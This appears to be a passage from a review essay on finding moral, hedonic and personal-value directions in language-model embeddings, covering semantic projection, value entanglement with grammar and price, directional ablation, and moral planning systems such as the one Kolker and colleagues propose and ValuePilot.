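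The correlation with human ratings varied widely. It was 0.94 for names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. Disagreement between raters explains little of this variation, because the ratings were very reliable in most of the experiments. According to *Semantic Projection* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, the method recovered danger in every category tested, but intelligence only in some. Success with some attributes therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction for a new one will work.

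The direction also depends on the words that define it. When Grand and colleagues used only one pole, such as the words for "large" without those for "small", the median correlation fell to 0.06. Even with both poles, each of the nine lines for an attribute was on average 57 degrees away from the mean of the other eight, where 90 degrees would mean no relationship. Averaging several lines makes the direction less dependent on any one pair of words.

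Grand and colleagues tested whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, had produced the correlations. They removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 31 combinations with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, so most of the agreement remained.

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) applied a similar method to the word embeddings inside more recent language models. They compared projections of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with the answers of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Kind–cruel is close to a moral scale, but rating the word "winter" as kind or cruel is much easier than judging an action. Judging an action can require the whole phrase, because "killing time" and "killing people" share a verb but differ morally.

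### A moral direction in BERT

The early studies of value directions, from 2021 to 2024, used models that are now far out of date, so they are useful mainly for showing what such a direction can pick up. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a moral direction in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and embedded the questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the embeddings varied most, and took that line as the moral direction.

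This procedure doesn't require labelling the verbs as good or bad, but choosing them has much the same effect as labelling them. Schramowski and colleagues used earlier results to select positive, neutral and negative verbs. When they used random verbs instead, the main line correlated only moderately or not at all with people's answers.

To test the direction, they asked 29 students and 234 online participants yes-or-no questions about 117 actions. BERT's scores correlated 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online participants' answers. In the examples below, 1 means everyone answered yes to "Should I …?" and −1 means everyone answered no. BERT's scores are scaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

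| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The direction scores "killing time" correctly, which would be impossible with a score for the verb alone. It gets "eating meat" badly wrong, at least for the online group, and gives "helping old people" almost no positive value.

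In the last row, nearly everyone said yes to having savings. Few people think of savings as a moral achievement, so respondents presumably said yes because savings are sensible. "Should I?" can be about prudence or manners as well as morality, so the high correlations are good evidence that BERT's embeddings contain a line from inadvisable to advisable, but weaker evidence that they contain one from wrong to virtuous.

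Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on 966 pairs of sentences in which a small change makes an innocent act wrong, such as firing a gun at a person instead of a paper target. The direction picked out the better act in 84 percent of the pairs. Here too, the wrong act often has a frightening or painful outcome, so a direction for unpleasantness might also have done well.

### Pleasantness as a direction

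Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for hedonic value using the "Utilitarianism" part of the ETHICS dataset. Online workers wrote short scenarios for this part and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would find them. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) gives the example of buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums. Despite the name "Utilitarianism", most scenarios like these involve no moral choice.

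Freire and colleagues embedded the scenarios with an OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, and again took the line of greatest variation. They used the workers' rankings only to fit a simple classifier, which mainly had to learn which end of the line was more pleasant. Using this line, the classifier identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.9 percent of new pairs. A version of BERT that other researchers had trained on all the rankings reached 74.6 percent.

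That comparison uses one of the most successful combinations of model and wording. Across all wordings and model sizes, the first component averaged only 53 to 63 percent correct (guessing would get 50 percent), depending on the model family and how scenarios were compared. Using 300 components instead of one raised the best result to 81.8 percent, so the embeddings contain more information about pleasantness than the first component captures. A direction fitted to people's ratings might capture more of it, but would require those ratings.

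As with BERT's verbs, the choice of material helped. Freire and colleagues point out that a dataset built to isolate pleasantness is itself a form of supervision, because it makes pleasantness one of the main ways the scenarios differ. The rankings also came from English-speaking workers in a few countries and reduced each experience to one number, which leaves out long-term effects on a person's life.

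### Moral and hedonic value in the same embedding

A study that measures only one kind of value can't show that the direction it finds is specific to that kind. The moral direction in BERT and the pleasantness direction in ada-002 might each capture a general difference between good and bad things.

*Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) deliberately combined several kinds of value in a single "fairness" direction for GPT-3.5 embeddings. The direction was the sum of five differences, including those from "it was sad" to "it was joyous", from "it was harmful" to "it was beneficial", and from prison and punishment to freedom and reward. Sentences that people considered fair and unfair fell into separate regions of the embedding space. The direction may be useful for sorting sentences, but because it includes joy, it can't show whether the embedding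 distinguishes fairness from joy.

Leshinskaya and Chakroff tested whether moral value can be distinguished from hedonic value in GPT-3.5 embeddings. They extracted both, along with a control attribute that was not a kind of value. Both kinds of value were separable from the control, so the scores reflected more than some general property of the sentences. But the two were deeply entangled with each other. For example, "winning the lottery" received a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although winning a lottery is not virtuous and losing a wallet is an accident.

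If the moral and hedonic directions are similar, a model of moral choice can give pleasant events a high moral score even when they have no moral content. Suppose each direction has a length of 1 and their cosine similarity is c. Moving a sentence one unit along the hedonic direction then also raises its moral score by c. With an invented value of c = 0.8, winning the lottery, treated as 3 units pleasant with no moral content, gets a moral score of 2.4.

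Suppose a profitable theft has 3 units toward wrong on the moral line and 3 units toward pleasant on the hedonic line. Its moral score is −3 + 0.8 × 3 = −0.6, and its hedonic score is 3 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.6. Both are close to zero, so the theft looks like a trivial act that brings little pleasure and does little wrong. This kind of overlap most distorts conflicts between gain and wrongdoing, which the harm-aversion model and others like it were built to explain. An act with 3 units each of kindness and pleasure gets an exaggerated score of 5.4 on both scales.

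Leshinskaya and Chakroff conclude that a language model can emulate a value function, but that researchers must separate the kinds of value before it can produce reasonable moral judgments. Their test used a single embedding from 2023. Later studies, including the one by Cho and colleagues, have looked for similar confusions in other models.

The overlap may partly reflect how people use words. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people's ratings on dozens of scales reduce to about three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar structure in language models, where three dimensions preserved between 40 and 55 percent of the variation in projections on their 28 scales. When they applied a transformation that makes directions more independent of each other, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20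 percent, which suggests that some of the overlap carries information about what people associate with each word.

People can associate two attributes and still tell them apart. Someone may have warm feelings about both lottery wins and organ donation but will say, if asked, that only organ donation is virtuous. An embedding is a good source of moral values only if its moral direction makes the same distinction, rather than just reproducing the warm feelings.

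### More recent directions

Later studies use newer models and draw finer distinctions. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) finds each value's direction by training a classifier to separate examples that express the value from examples that don't. The direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3, the words closest to the "achievement" direction included "perseverance", and those closest to "hedonism" included "indulge" and "treats".

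Achievement and hedonism are values in the everyday sense of things people care about in life. A direction for either one shows what a text is about more than how good an act is. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) also study values in this sense. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, they recovered the structure of a standard personal values questionnaire from embeddings of its items.

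Other researchers divide morality into several directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for directions that match Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, such as care and fairness. At each layer of two models, it compares these directions with people's moral perceptions. *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* extends the comparison to human brain activity, concepts and behaviour. Several moral directions would suit a model of choice better than one, since two people may disapprove of the same act for different reasons.

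Cho and colleagues collected moral ratings of 68 sentences from people, with 41 raters for each sentence. The sentences' projections onto a single moral direction correlated 0.82 with these ratings in a newer OpenAI embedding but only 0.53 in one from Google. When Cho and colleagues asked six language models to rate the sentences directly, the correlations with the human ratings were between 0.91 and 0.98.

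Asking therefore predicts average ratings better, at least for sentences that range from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs. The advantage of a projection for a theory of cognition is that researchers can inspect each step from the sentence to the score. If a score is wrong, as with the lottery, they can measure how much the moral direction overlaps with others and try to correct it.

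### Learning values from a few examples

A direction defined by opposite phrases gives each sentence one score, regardless of who is judging it. Modeling a particular person requires learning that person's values, preferably from a few examples. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether this is easier with a representation that matches people's judgments of which actions are similar.

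Their learner predicts the value of a new action from the values of similar actions it already knows. In the simplest case it knows two actions, with values y₁ and y₂, and the new action is equally similar to both. The prediction is

ŷ = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

where c is the similarity of the new action to each known one and k is the similarity of the known actions to each other. Suppose shoplifting has a value of −6 and stealing candy a value of −4, and the new action is picking a pocket. With c = 0.5 and k = 0.25, the learner predicts 0.5 × (−10) / 1.25 = −4.

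If the learner's representation puts c at 0.1 instead, the prediction is −0.8, and picking pockets looks almost harmless. An error of the same size in k, which raises it to 0.65, changes the prediction only to about −3. Recognising that a new act resembles a known one matters more than knowing how the known acts relate to each other. Wynn and colleagues derived this result for the general case and also found it with human ratings.

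The main experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to each other. Wynn and colleagues then took similarities from 16 embedding models and from four versions of GPT asked to rate pairs of actions. For each model, a learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, and after each choice it received the human moral rating with random noise added. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

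Learners whose similarities agreed more closely with people's chose more moral actions and fewer immoral ones, both while learning and when they faced the new actions. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings on ten scales, including honesty and fairness, and got similar results on all but one. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like similarities gave no significant advantage with new actions. The researchers' explanation is that difficulty depends on each person's abilities.

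Perhaps a human-like representation makes everything easier to learn. Wynn and colleagues checked this by rewarding learners for the number of characters in a description, and found that human-like similarities were not the best basis for learning length. This is a weak check, because the length of a description has nothing to do with its meaning. Language models with more human-like similarities may also be better models in general, and comparing models can't separate the effect of similarity from that of general quality. In simulations, Wynn and colleagues varied similarity alone, and performance fell as they corrupted it. But they had calculated the similarities from the moral scores, so corrupting them was bound to remove information about value.

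The experiment also provides little evidence so far about differences between people. The learners were meant to adapt to an individual, but the ratings on the ten scales were averages over 20 people. The raters were English-speaking Americans, and all the actions came from one category of the ETHICS dataset.

The learner was an algorithm, so the results don't show that people extend their values to new acts in this way. Maier and colleagues' dilemmas, which let people see the consequences of their decisions, could help test whether they do. If people generalise by similarity of meaning, learning that a lie ended badly should increase their opposition to fraud more than their opposition to killing, because fraud is closer to lying. If they learn only whether to trust moral rules in general, their opposition to both should grow by about the same amount.

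## Whether embeddings keep kinds of value apart

A moral score is useful in a model of choice only if it doesn't rise with pleasure, money or other things that people call good. GPT-3.5 embeddings failed this test in 2023 because winning the lottery got a high moral score. Later studies covered more models and more kinds of value.

### When directions overlap

If the moral and hedonic directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 4 units of pleasantness to a sentence raises its moral score by 2. Moral content should raise the pleasantness score in the same proportion, but in practice the distortion can be one-sided.

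Suppose the moral direction is (1, 0) and the direction for good grammar is (0.5, 0.87). Their cosine is again 0.5. Replacing a cruel deed with a kind one moves a sentence 4 units to the right. Its moral score rises by 4 and its grammar score by 2, although the grammar is no better. Adding grammatical errors moves the sentence 4 units down. Its grammar score falls by about 3.5, and its moral score stays the same.

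Kind acts usually please somebody, so moral and hedonic scores for everyday acts would correlate even if the embedding's directions for them were perfectly separate. Correlated scores are therefore not enough to show a distortion. To test for one, researchers need sentences in which moral and hedonic value vary independently.

### Kind deeds in bad grammar

Cho and colleagues wrote two sets of 68 such sentences, based on 17 actions that range from attacking a crowded venue to donating a kidney. In the first set, each action appears in four versions, from correct English to English with four or more errors. In the second, the four versions of each action differ in the price of a background object. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

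People's moral ratings of the first set were almost unrelated to a separate group's grammar ratings, with a correlation of 0.05. For the second set, Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the standard and collected no human ratings, so that half of the study can show that a model misjudges prices but not that people would do better.

The language models rated the same sentences. The table gives correlations for some of them:

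| Model | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices | Price ratings with the model's own moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
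| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Cho and colleagues call this confusion value entanglement. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46 according to the paper's main text and 0.48 according to its appendix. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence that begins "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects", which is missing the "s" in "savings" and which people rated at 4.95.

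The human grammar ratings also have oddities. People rated "I donate my kidney to save a stranger's life" only 0.83, although it is correct English, and rated "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" 8.56. At least in this pair, the error doesn't favour the kind act.

The models' moral ratings closely matched people's and hardly varied with grammar or price, so the confusion ran in only one direction. This helps anyone who wants only a moral score, but a model of moral choice also needs an accurate measure of what a person stands to gain. Suppose a source of values understates the value of money by a third whenever someone earns it by doing harm. A person who requires 50p per shock would then seem to accept about 33p, and a researcher would estimate their harm-aversion parameter κ at 0.25 instead of 0.33.

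### Which models confuse them

The largest commercial models in the study and some open models, including GPT-OSS 120B, showed almost no entanglement in their ratings. The small commercial model GPT-5.4 Nano still mixed up morality and price. Across all the models, the number of parameters was unrelated to the strength of the entanglement. Models from the same family tended to resemble each other, so Cho and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more than size.

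The prompt also mattered. Cho and colleagues asked the models that had shown an effect to reason step by step before answering. The correlation with morality was then no longer significant in any of the 11 models tested on grammar, and it remained significant in only 4 of the 19 tested on price. Giving the models a few rated example sentences made the confusion of grammar with morality worse in 10 of the 11. Most of these models can evidently distinguish grammar from morality but don't always do so when they answer without reasoning first.

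In Qwen2.5 7B, Cho and colleagues found that morality and grammar ratings still correlated 0.49 after controlling for how improbable each sentence was under the model. They used this control because immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both be unusual, which could by itself make the ratings correlate.

Pleasantness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kind deeds are pleasant to read about and cruel ones unpleasant, so the models might have responded to pleasantness rather than morality. To test this, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral sentences about events such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a rotting rat. In the 11 models with a grammar effect, pleasantness correlated less strongly with grammar ratings than morality did (0.18 on average, compared with 0.37). Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of the 19 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B the correlation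 was 0.85, higher than for morality.

Cho and colleagues then wrote sentences that combined good deeds with bad luck and bad deeds with good luck. In one, a worker who has stayed late and missed the last train takes the blame for a colleague's mistake. Qwen2.5 7B's moral and price ratings correlated at 0.45 on these sentences, and at 0.46 after controlling for pleasantness. Morality therefore seems to have an effect of its own, but the pleasantness ratings came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, not people. In those ratings, morality and pleasantness still correlated at 0.67.

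None of these tests had a model rate the virtue of something pleasant but morally neutral, such as a hot bath. A model whose moral ratings are unaffected by grammar and price could still rate a lottery win as virtuous, so the 2023 result needs a direct test in newer models.

### Confusion in the embeddings

Good ratings from a large model do not guarantee good embeddings. Companies keep the internal activations of their commercial models private, so Cho and colleagues tested separate embedding models from OpenAI and Google. They used the directions between the embeddings of opposite phrases.

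In OpenAI's embedding, the moral scores were unrelated to people's grammar ratings (−0.01). But the grammar scores correlated 0.68 with people's moral ratings and only 0.14 with their grammar ratings, so the grammar direction mostly measured morality. The grammar scores in Google's embedding had the same problem (0.59 with moral ratings and −0.09 with grammar ratings), and the moral scores there also correlated 0.33 with people's grammar ratings. Moral and price scores correlated 0.62 in Google's embedding but were almost unrelated in OpenAI's.

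A direction that barely tracks grammar may not be a fair test of whether an embedding can separate grammar from morality. The grammar direction ran from phrases such as "poorly written" to ones such as "well written", which contrast criticism with praise as well as bad grammar with good. If an embedding holds little information about errors, the direction may pick up mainly the contrast between criticism and praise. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) argues more generally that developers optimise embeddings for prediction and for finding relevant text, which doesn't make them good measuring instruments.

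Cho and colleagues could avoid this difficulty in open models by defining the grammar direction with pairs such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store". They then projected the activations from each layer (one of the model's successive processing stages). Moral and grammar scores still correlated at 0.75 in layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B.

The correlation between moral and price scores in the same model was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17, so a researcher would find virtue associated with expensive objects at one layer and with cheap ones at the other. Plisiecki points out that each layer mixes meaning with syntax and surface features differently, which makes it hard to justify measuring at any particular layer.

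Moral, grammar and price scores were already correlated in the base versions of three open models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues suggest that models learn this correlation partly because people use "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike, though they did not test this.

Later training can still change the geometry a great deal. In Mistral Small 24B, the correlations before and after this training differed by more than 1 at the layers compared, so they must have had opposite signs. But in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations were about the same before and after.

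### Reversing the moral direction

Correlated scores don't show that moral information causes a model's mistakes about price. To test this, Cho and colleagues used directional ablation, which changes a model's activations along one direction while the model is working. If d is the moral direction, scaled to a length of 1, each activation x becomes

x′ = x − α × (d · x) × d

With α = 1, this removes the part of x along d. If d is (1, 0) and x is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). With α = 2, the result is (−3, 2), so the activation moves from 3 units toward virtue to 3 units toward vice.

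Cho and colleagues used the doubled ablation because the single one did not reliably change the models' moral ratings. At the most effective layer, the doubled ablation raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. (Elsewhere the paper gives the correlation without ablation as 0.24 or 0.30.) Grammar ratings also became more accurate, and two other models showed similar improvements. Ratings of unrelated attributes, such as animal size, did not change.

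This is good evidence that the moral direction affects price ratings. But the doubled version reverses the moral information instead of removing it, so the result doesn't show that the model's price ratings would be better without that information.

Suppose a kind deed wrongly adds 4 points to a price rating. If all 4 points depend on the ablated direction, single ablation removes the error, while doubled ablation turns it into −4, which is just as inaccurate. If only 2 points depend on that direction and the other 2 reach the rating by another route, single ablation leaves an error of 2. On this account, doubled ablation works because it turns the first 2 points into −2, which cancels the other 2.

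The moral ratings suggest that there are other routes. After the reversal, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated 0.68 with people's, down from 0.92. If they had depended entirely on the reversed direction, the correlation should have become negative. Cho and colleagues also suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly. If so, a projection onto one line would miss some of what the model represents about right and wrong.

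### Six moral concerns

Moral values can also overlap with one another. The six-part version of Moral Foundations Theory lists care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The first three protect individuals, and the last three hold groups together.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for a direction for each of six moral concerns in small open models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each concern, a classifier learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Six non-moral directions built the same way, for features including tense, topic and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013.

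The six moral directions therefore have something in common, but they are far from lying along a single line. After their average is subtracted, they span five independent dimensions, the most that six directions can. This is not strong evidence of separate concerns, because six random directions would also span five.

The cosine depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral attributes with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between the attributes' directions rose to 0.53, because every direction then included the same shift away from neutral text. A cosine of 0.26 is therefore meaningful only when compared with a control built in the same way.

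It is also unclear what the moral directions share, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not compare them with sentences that are emotional but not moral. Another limitation is that the directions distinguish moral text from neutral text, not right from wrong. They can indicate that a sentence is about loyalty, but a model of choice must distinguish loyal acts from disloyal ones.

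The directions did not fall into the theory's two groups. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence for the grouping, because there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, which gives a one-in-ten probability of a match by chance.

Reblitz-Richardson also found directions for dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, so that care conflicts with authority. On average, only 12 percent of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane formed by its two concerns, compared with 4 percent for pairs of concerns not involved in it. Much of the rest may reflect the dilemmas' storytelling style, but a care score and an authority score together may still not capture what the language model represents about such a conflict.

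### Values arranged in a circle

In his theory of personal values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges 19 values, such as security, power and having a good time, in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, conflict. The standard questionnaire has 57 short items, three for each value. Each item describes a person's goals, and respondents say how similar they are to that person.

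Pellert and colleagues tried to recover this arrangement from embeddings of the items. They calculated how similar each pair of values was and compared the results with people's answers from 49 countries. Across the 171 pairs, the embedding similarities had a correlation of 0.74 with the human similarities, accounting for 55 percent of their variance.

At first, the embeddings showed hardly any opposition between values, because the items are all worded so similarly. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of all 57 items from each item. For example, two items at (5, 1) and (5, −1) would have a cosine of 0.92, but subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. This step is bound to make some similarities negative, so the evidence lies in which ones became negative, and these tended to be the ones the theory predicts. Universalism,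 which includes concern for others and for nature, ended up roughly opposite power.

The figure of 55 percent comes from the best of five embedding models. The questionnaire is freely available online, so the models may have seen it in training, perhaps along with discussions of the theory. Even so, the result shows that an embedding can distinguish many goals and relate them to each other much as people do. The comparison used only the questionnaire's own items, so it does not show that the embedding contains a good measure of how far an action serves each goal.

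### People's ratings overlap too

Schwartz's circle describes 19 values that are related in people, so an embedding in which they were all independent would be wrong. People's ratings of words also share a good–bad dimension, so some overlap between moral and hedonic value might make an embedding more human-like.

Kozlowski and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They calculated how strongly each pair of their scales correlated in people's ratings and in a language model's embeddings. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so scales that correlate in people's ratings usually correlate in the embeddings too. The correlations between scales were weaker in the embeddings than in people's ratings.

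The overlap also affected the model's answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the word "winter" toward "beautiful" in the embedding, the model became more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel". Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, they reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

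However, the question of whether winter is kind or cruel has no correct answer, so people can rely on little except a general feeling about winter. Grammar has rules, and people applied them to cruel and kind sentences alike, so the objection doesn't excuse the grammar results. The objection is stronger for price, because nobody asked people to estimate the value of a watch or a chair in a sentence about a terrible crime. It is strongest for pleasantness, which people may really associate with virtue.

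To tell a human-like overlap from a model's error, researchers could have people rate the same sentences for morality and pleasantness, and then fit

model's moral score = a × people's moral rating + b × people's pleasantness rating

after putting all three on comparable scales. If the model shares people's associations and nothing more, their moral ratings already include the overlap, and b should be close to zero. If b is clearly positive, the model is adding pleasantness that people leave out. For example, suppose people rate a lottery win 0 for morality and 9 for pleasantness. With b = 0.3, the model gives it a moral score of 2.7. The test would need many raters per sentence, because noise in the moral ratings can make b look positive when it isn't.

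A model might also resemble people who answer in a hurry. Hurried participants barely distinguished between five moral questions about Emily's nut cake. Researchers could test this by having people rate grammar or price under the same time pressure. If hurried people also rated cruel sentences as less grammatical, value entanglement would resemble a human first impression. It might then belong in a model of snap judgments, but a model of considered judgments would still have to remove it.

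## From value scores to chosen actions

Even an embedding that kept moral value perfectly separate from pleasure and price would score only one description at a time. Someone who finds a wallet, however, has to choose among sequences of actions with uncertain results. To model this choice, a modeller has to add several things that the scores don't contain.

### What a sentence score leaves out

Suppose the finder is considering walking to the owner's address. As before, returning the wallet is worth 6, each walk subtracts 1, and pocketing the cash is worth 4. The owner is at home half the time. If nobody answers, the finder can come back later, which takes another walk, or use a shared letterbox, from which the wallet reaches the owner two times in three. Coming back is worth 6 − 1 = 5, and the letterbox is worth 2/3 × 6 = 4. Setting out is therefore worth −1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, slightly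 more than keeping the cash. If the finder would never make a second trip, setting out is worth only 4, yet the sentence "I walked to the owner's house" gets the same score in both cases.

Scoring each step separately doesn't solve this. "I set off to return the wallet" sounds virtuous mainly because of where it is likely to lead, so its score already includes some of the ending. Suppose setting off scores 3, ringing the bell 3 and handing over the wallet 6. The total is 12, twice the score of the handover alone, and describing more steps would raise it. One remedy is to add up only the changes in score from one state to the next. Starting from 0, the changes are 3, 0 and 3, which sum to 6 however many steps are described.

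A model can also count the same harm twice if it scores both an act and its result. Suppose the finder's gain from a stranger's cash scores 4, the act of keeping it scores −3, and the owner's loss scores −2, but 2 of the 3 points against the act reflect only the owner's loss. The correct total for keeping the cash is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, while adding the full scores gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. If the only alternative scores 0, this mistake changes the choice. To avoid it, the modeller has to find out how wrong the act seems when the result is the same either way, for example when the owner will lose the money whatever the finder does.

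A further difficulty is that when outcomes are uncertain, two sets of scores with the same order can lead to different choices. Suppose a returned wallet scores 6, the cash 4 and a lost wallet 0, postage is free, and a posted wallet arrives 70 percent of the time. Posting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the finder posts the wallet instead of keeping the cash. If an embedding gives the returned wallet 5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, posting is worth 3.5 and the finder keeps the cash, even though the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99. A close match with people's ratings is therefore not enough to show that a planner can use the scores.

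Finally, the same words can describe different acts. Two finders may both pocket the wallet, one to post it back to its owner and the other to spend the cash. A planner could write the purpose into each description before scoring it, but the choice would then depend on wording. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which researchers reversed language models' moral verdicts by rewording scenarios without changing their moral content. Those models are long out of date, but even rare errors of this kind matter to a planner, because picking the highest-scoring of many descriptions tends to select those whose scores are too high by accident.

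### A complete specification

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, set out what a moral planner has to contain. They want to design machines, not describe people, and they don't compare their planner's choices with anyone's. Their planner has states, actions and probabilities like any other, but replaces the single reward with several "moral considerations". Each has five parts:

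- A type of information, called moral worth. It could be a number or simply yes or no.
- A judgement function, which gives the moral worth of one step from the state, the action and the next state.
- An aggregation rule, which combines the worth of different steps and takes account of their probabilities.
- A preference order over amounts of worth.
- A test of whether two amounts are practically the same, which the algorithm uses to decide when to stop calculating.

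An embedding could supply the judgement function. The designer has to supply the rest.

The main example is a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, and Hal's next delivery is two hours away. Each hour he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60 percent chance that both live, a 15 percent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 percent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 percent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing is worth −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. If Hal waits, his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so waiting is worth 0.84 × −10 = −8.4.

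A rule against stealing needs a different method of aggregation. Its value is binary, either violated or not, and a plan violates it if any step has a nonzero chance of doing so. Because the planner doesn't multiply this value by probability, it can represent an absolute prohibition, which the harm-aversion model could not.

When considerations conflict, the designer can rank them. If they have equal rank, the planner uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's "hypothetical retrospection", which means imagining how a decision will look from each possible ending. An ending counts against a plan if another plan could have ended better and was also the better choice in advance. When only deaths matter, no ending counts against stealing, even one in which Carla dies, because stealing was the better choice in advance. Waiting has an 84 percent chance of an ending that counts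 against it. If the rule against stealing is added with equal rank, stealing has a 100 percent chance of an ending that counts against it, so the planner selects waiting for Hal.

The planner's choice depends heavily on the details of the scenario. Kolker and colleagues also ran a longer version with a delivery 200 minutes away and a 60 percent risk of death every ten minutes. In that version, the planner chose to steal even with the rule, and chose to wait only when Carla's life ranked above Hal's.

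Planners that earn points for good deeds may also repeat them forever. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an investment system that donates to charity until it goes bankrupt. They prevent this by limiting what a plan may cost. In the wallet case, a finder who earned 6 points whenever the owner recovered the wallet could steal it back and return it again. Adding up changes in score would also prevent this, because stealing the wallet back would lose the same 6 points.

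The model still leaves out intention, because the judgement function uses only the state, the action and the next state, and the planner works backward only from final outcomes. The two finders who pocket the wallet for different reasons therefore get the same score until one of them spends the money.

### ValuePilot

Several recent systems use value scores to choose actions. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) ranks the possible actions in a household situation. It takes descriptions of the situation and the actions, along with a person's ratings from 0 to 1 of how much they care about curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. A small language model scores each action from −1 to 1 on all six values. It was trained on 11,938 scenarios that GPT-4 wrote and scored, and that people then reviewed.

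The choice step first pushes the person's ratings towards 0 or 1. If p′ is the adjusted rating for one value and ρ is the action's score on it, the action gets

r = 0.3 × (1 − | |ρ| − p′ |) + 0.7 × ρ

The first term raises the score when the action's relevance to a value matches how much the person cares about that value. The system then adjusts r for the situation, compares every pair of actions on each value, and weights the comparisons by p′.

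The first term ignores whether the action serves the value or violates it. Suppose keeping the cash scores −1 for fairness. Then r is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for someone who cares about fairness as much as possible (p′ close to 1), and −0.7 for someone who doesn't care at all. The formula treats the violation as milder for the person who minds it more. A model of moral choice should not have this error, even though the weighting by p′ in the last step works against it.

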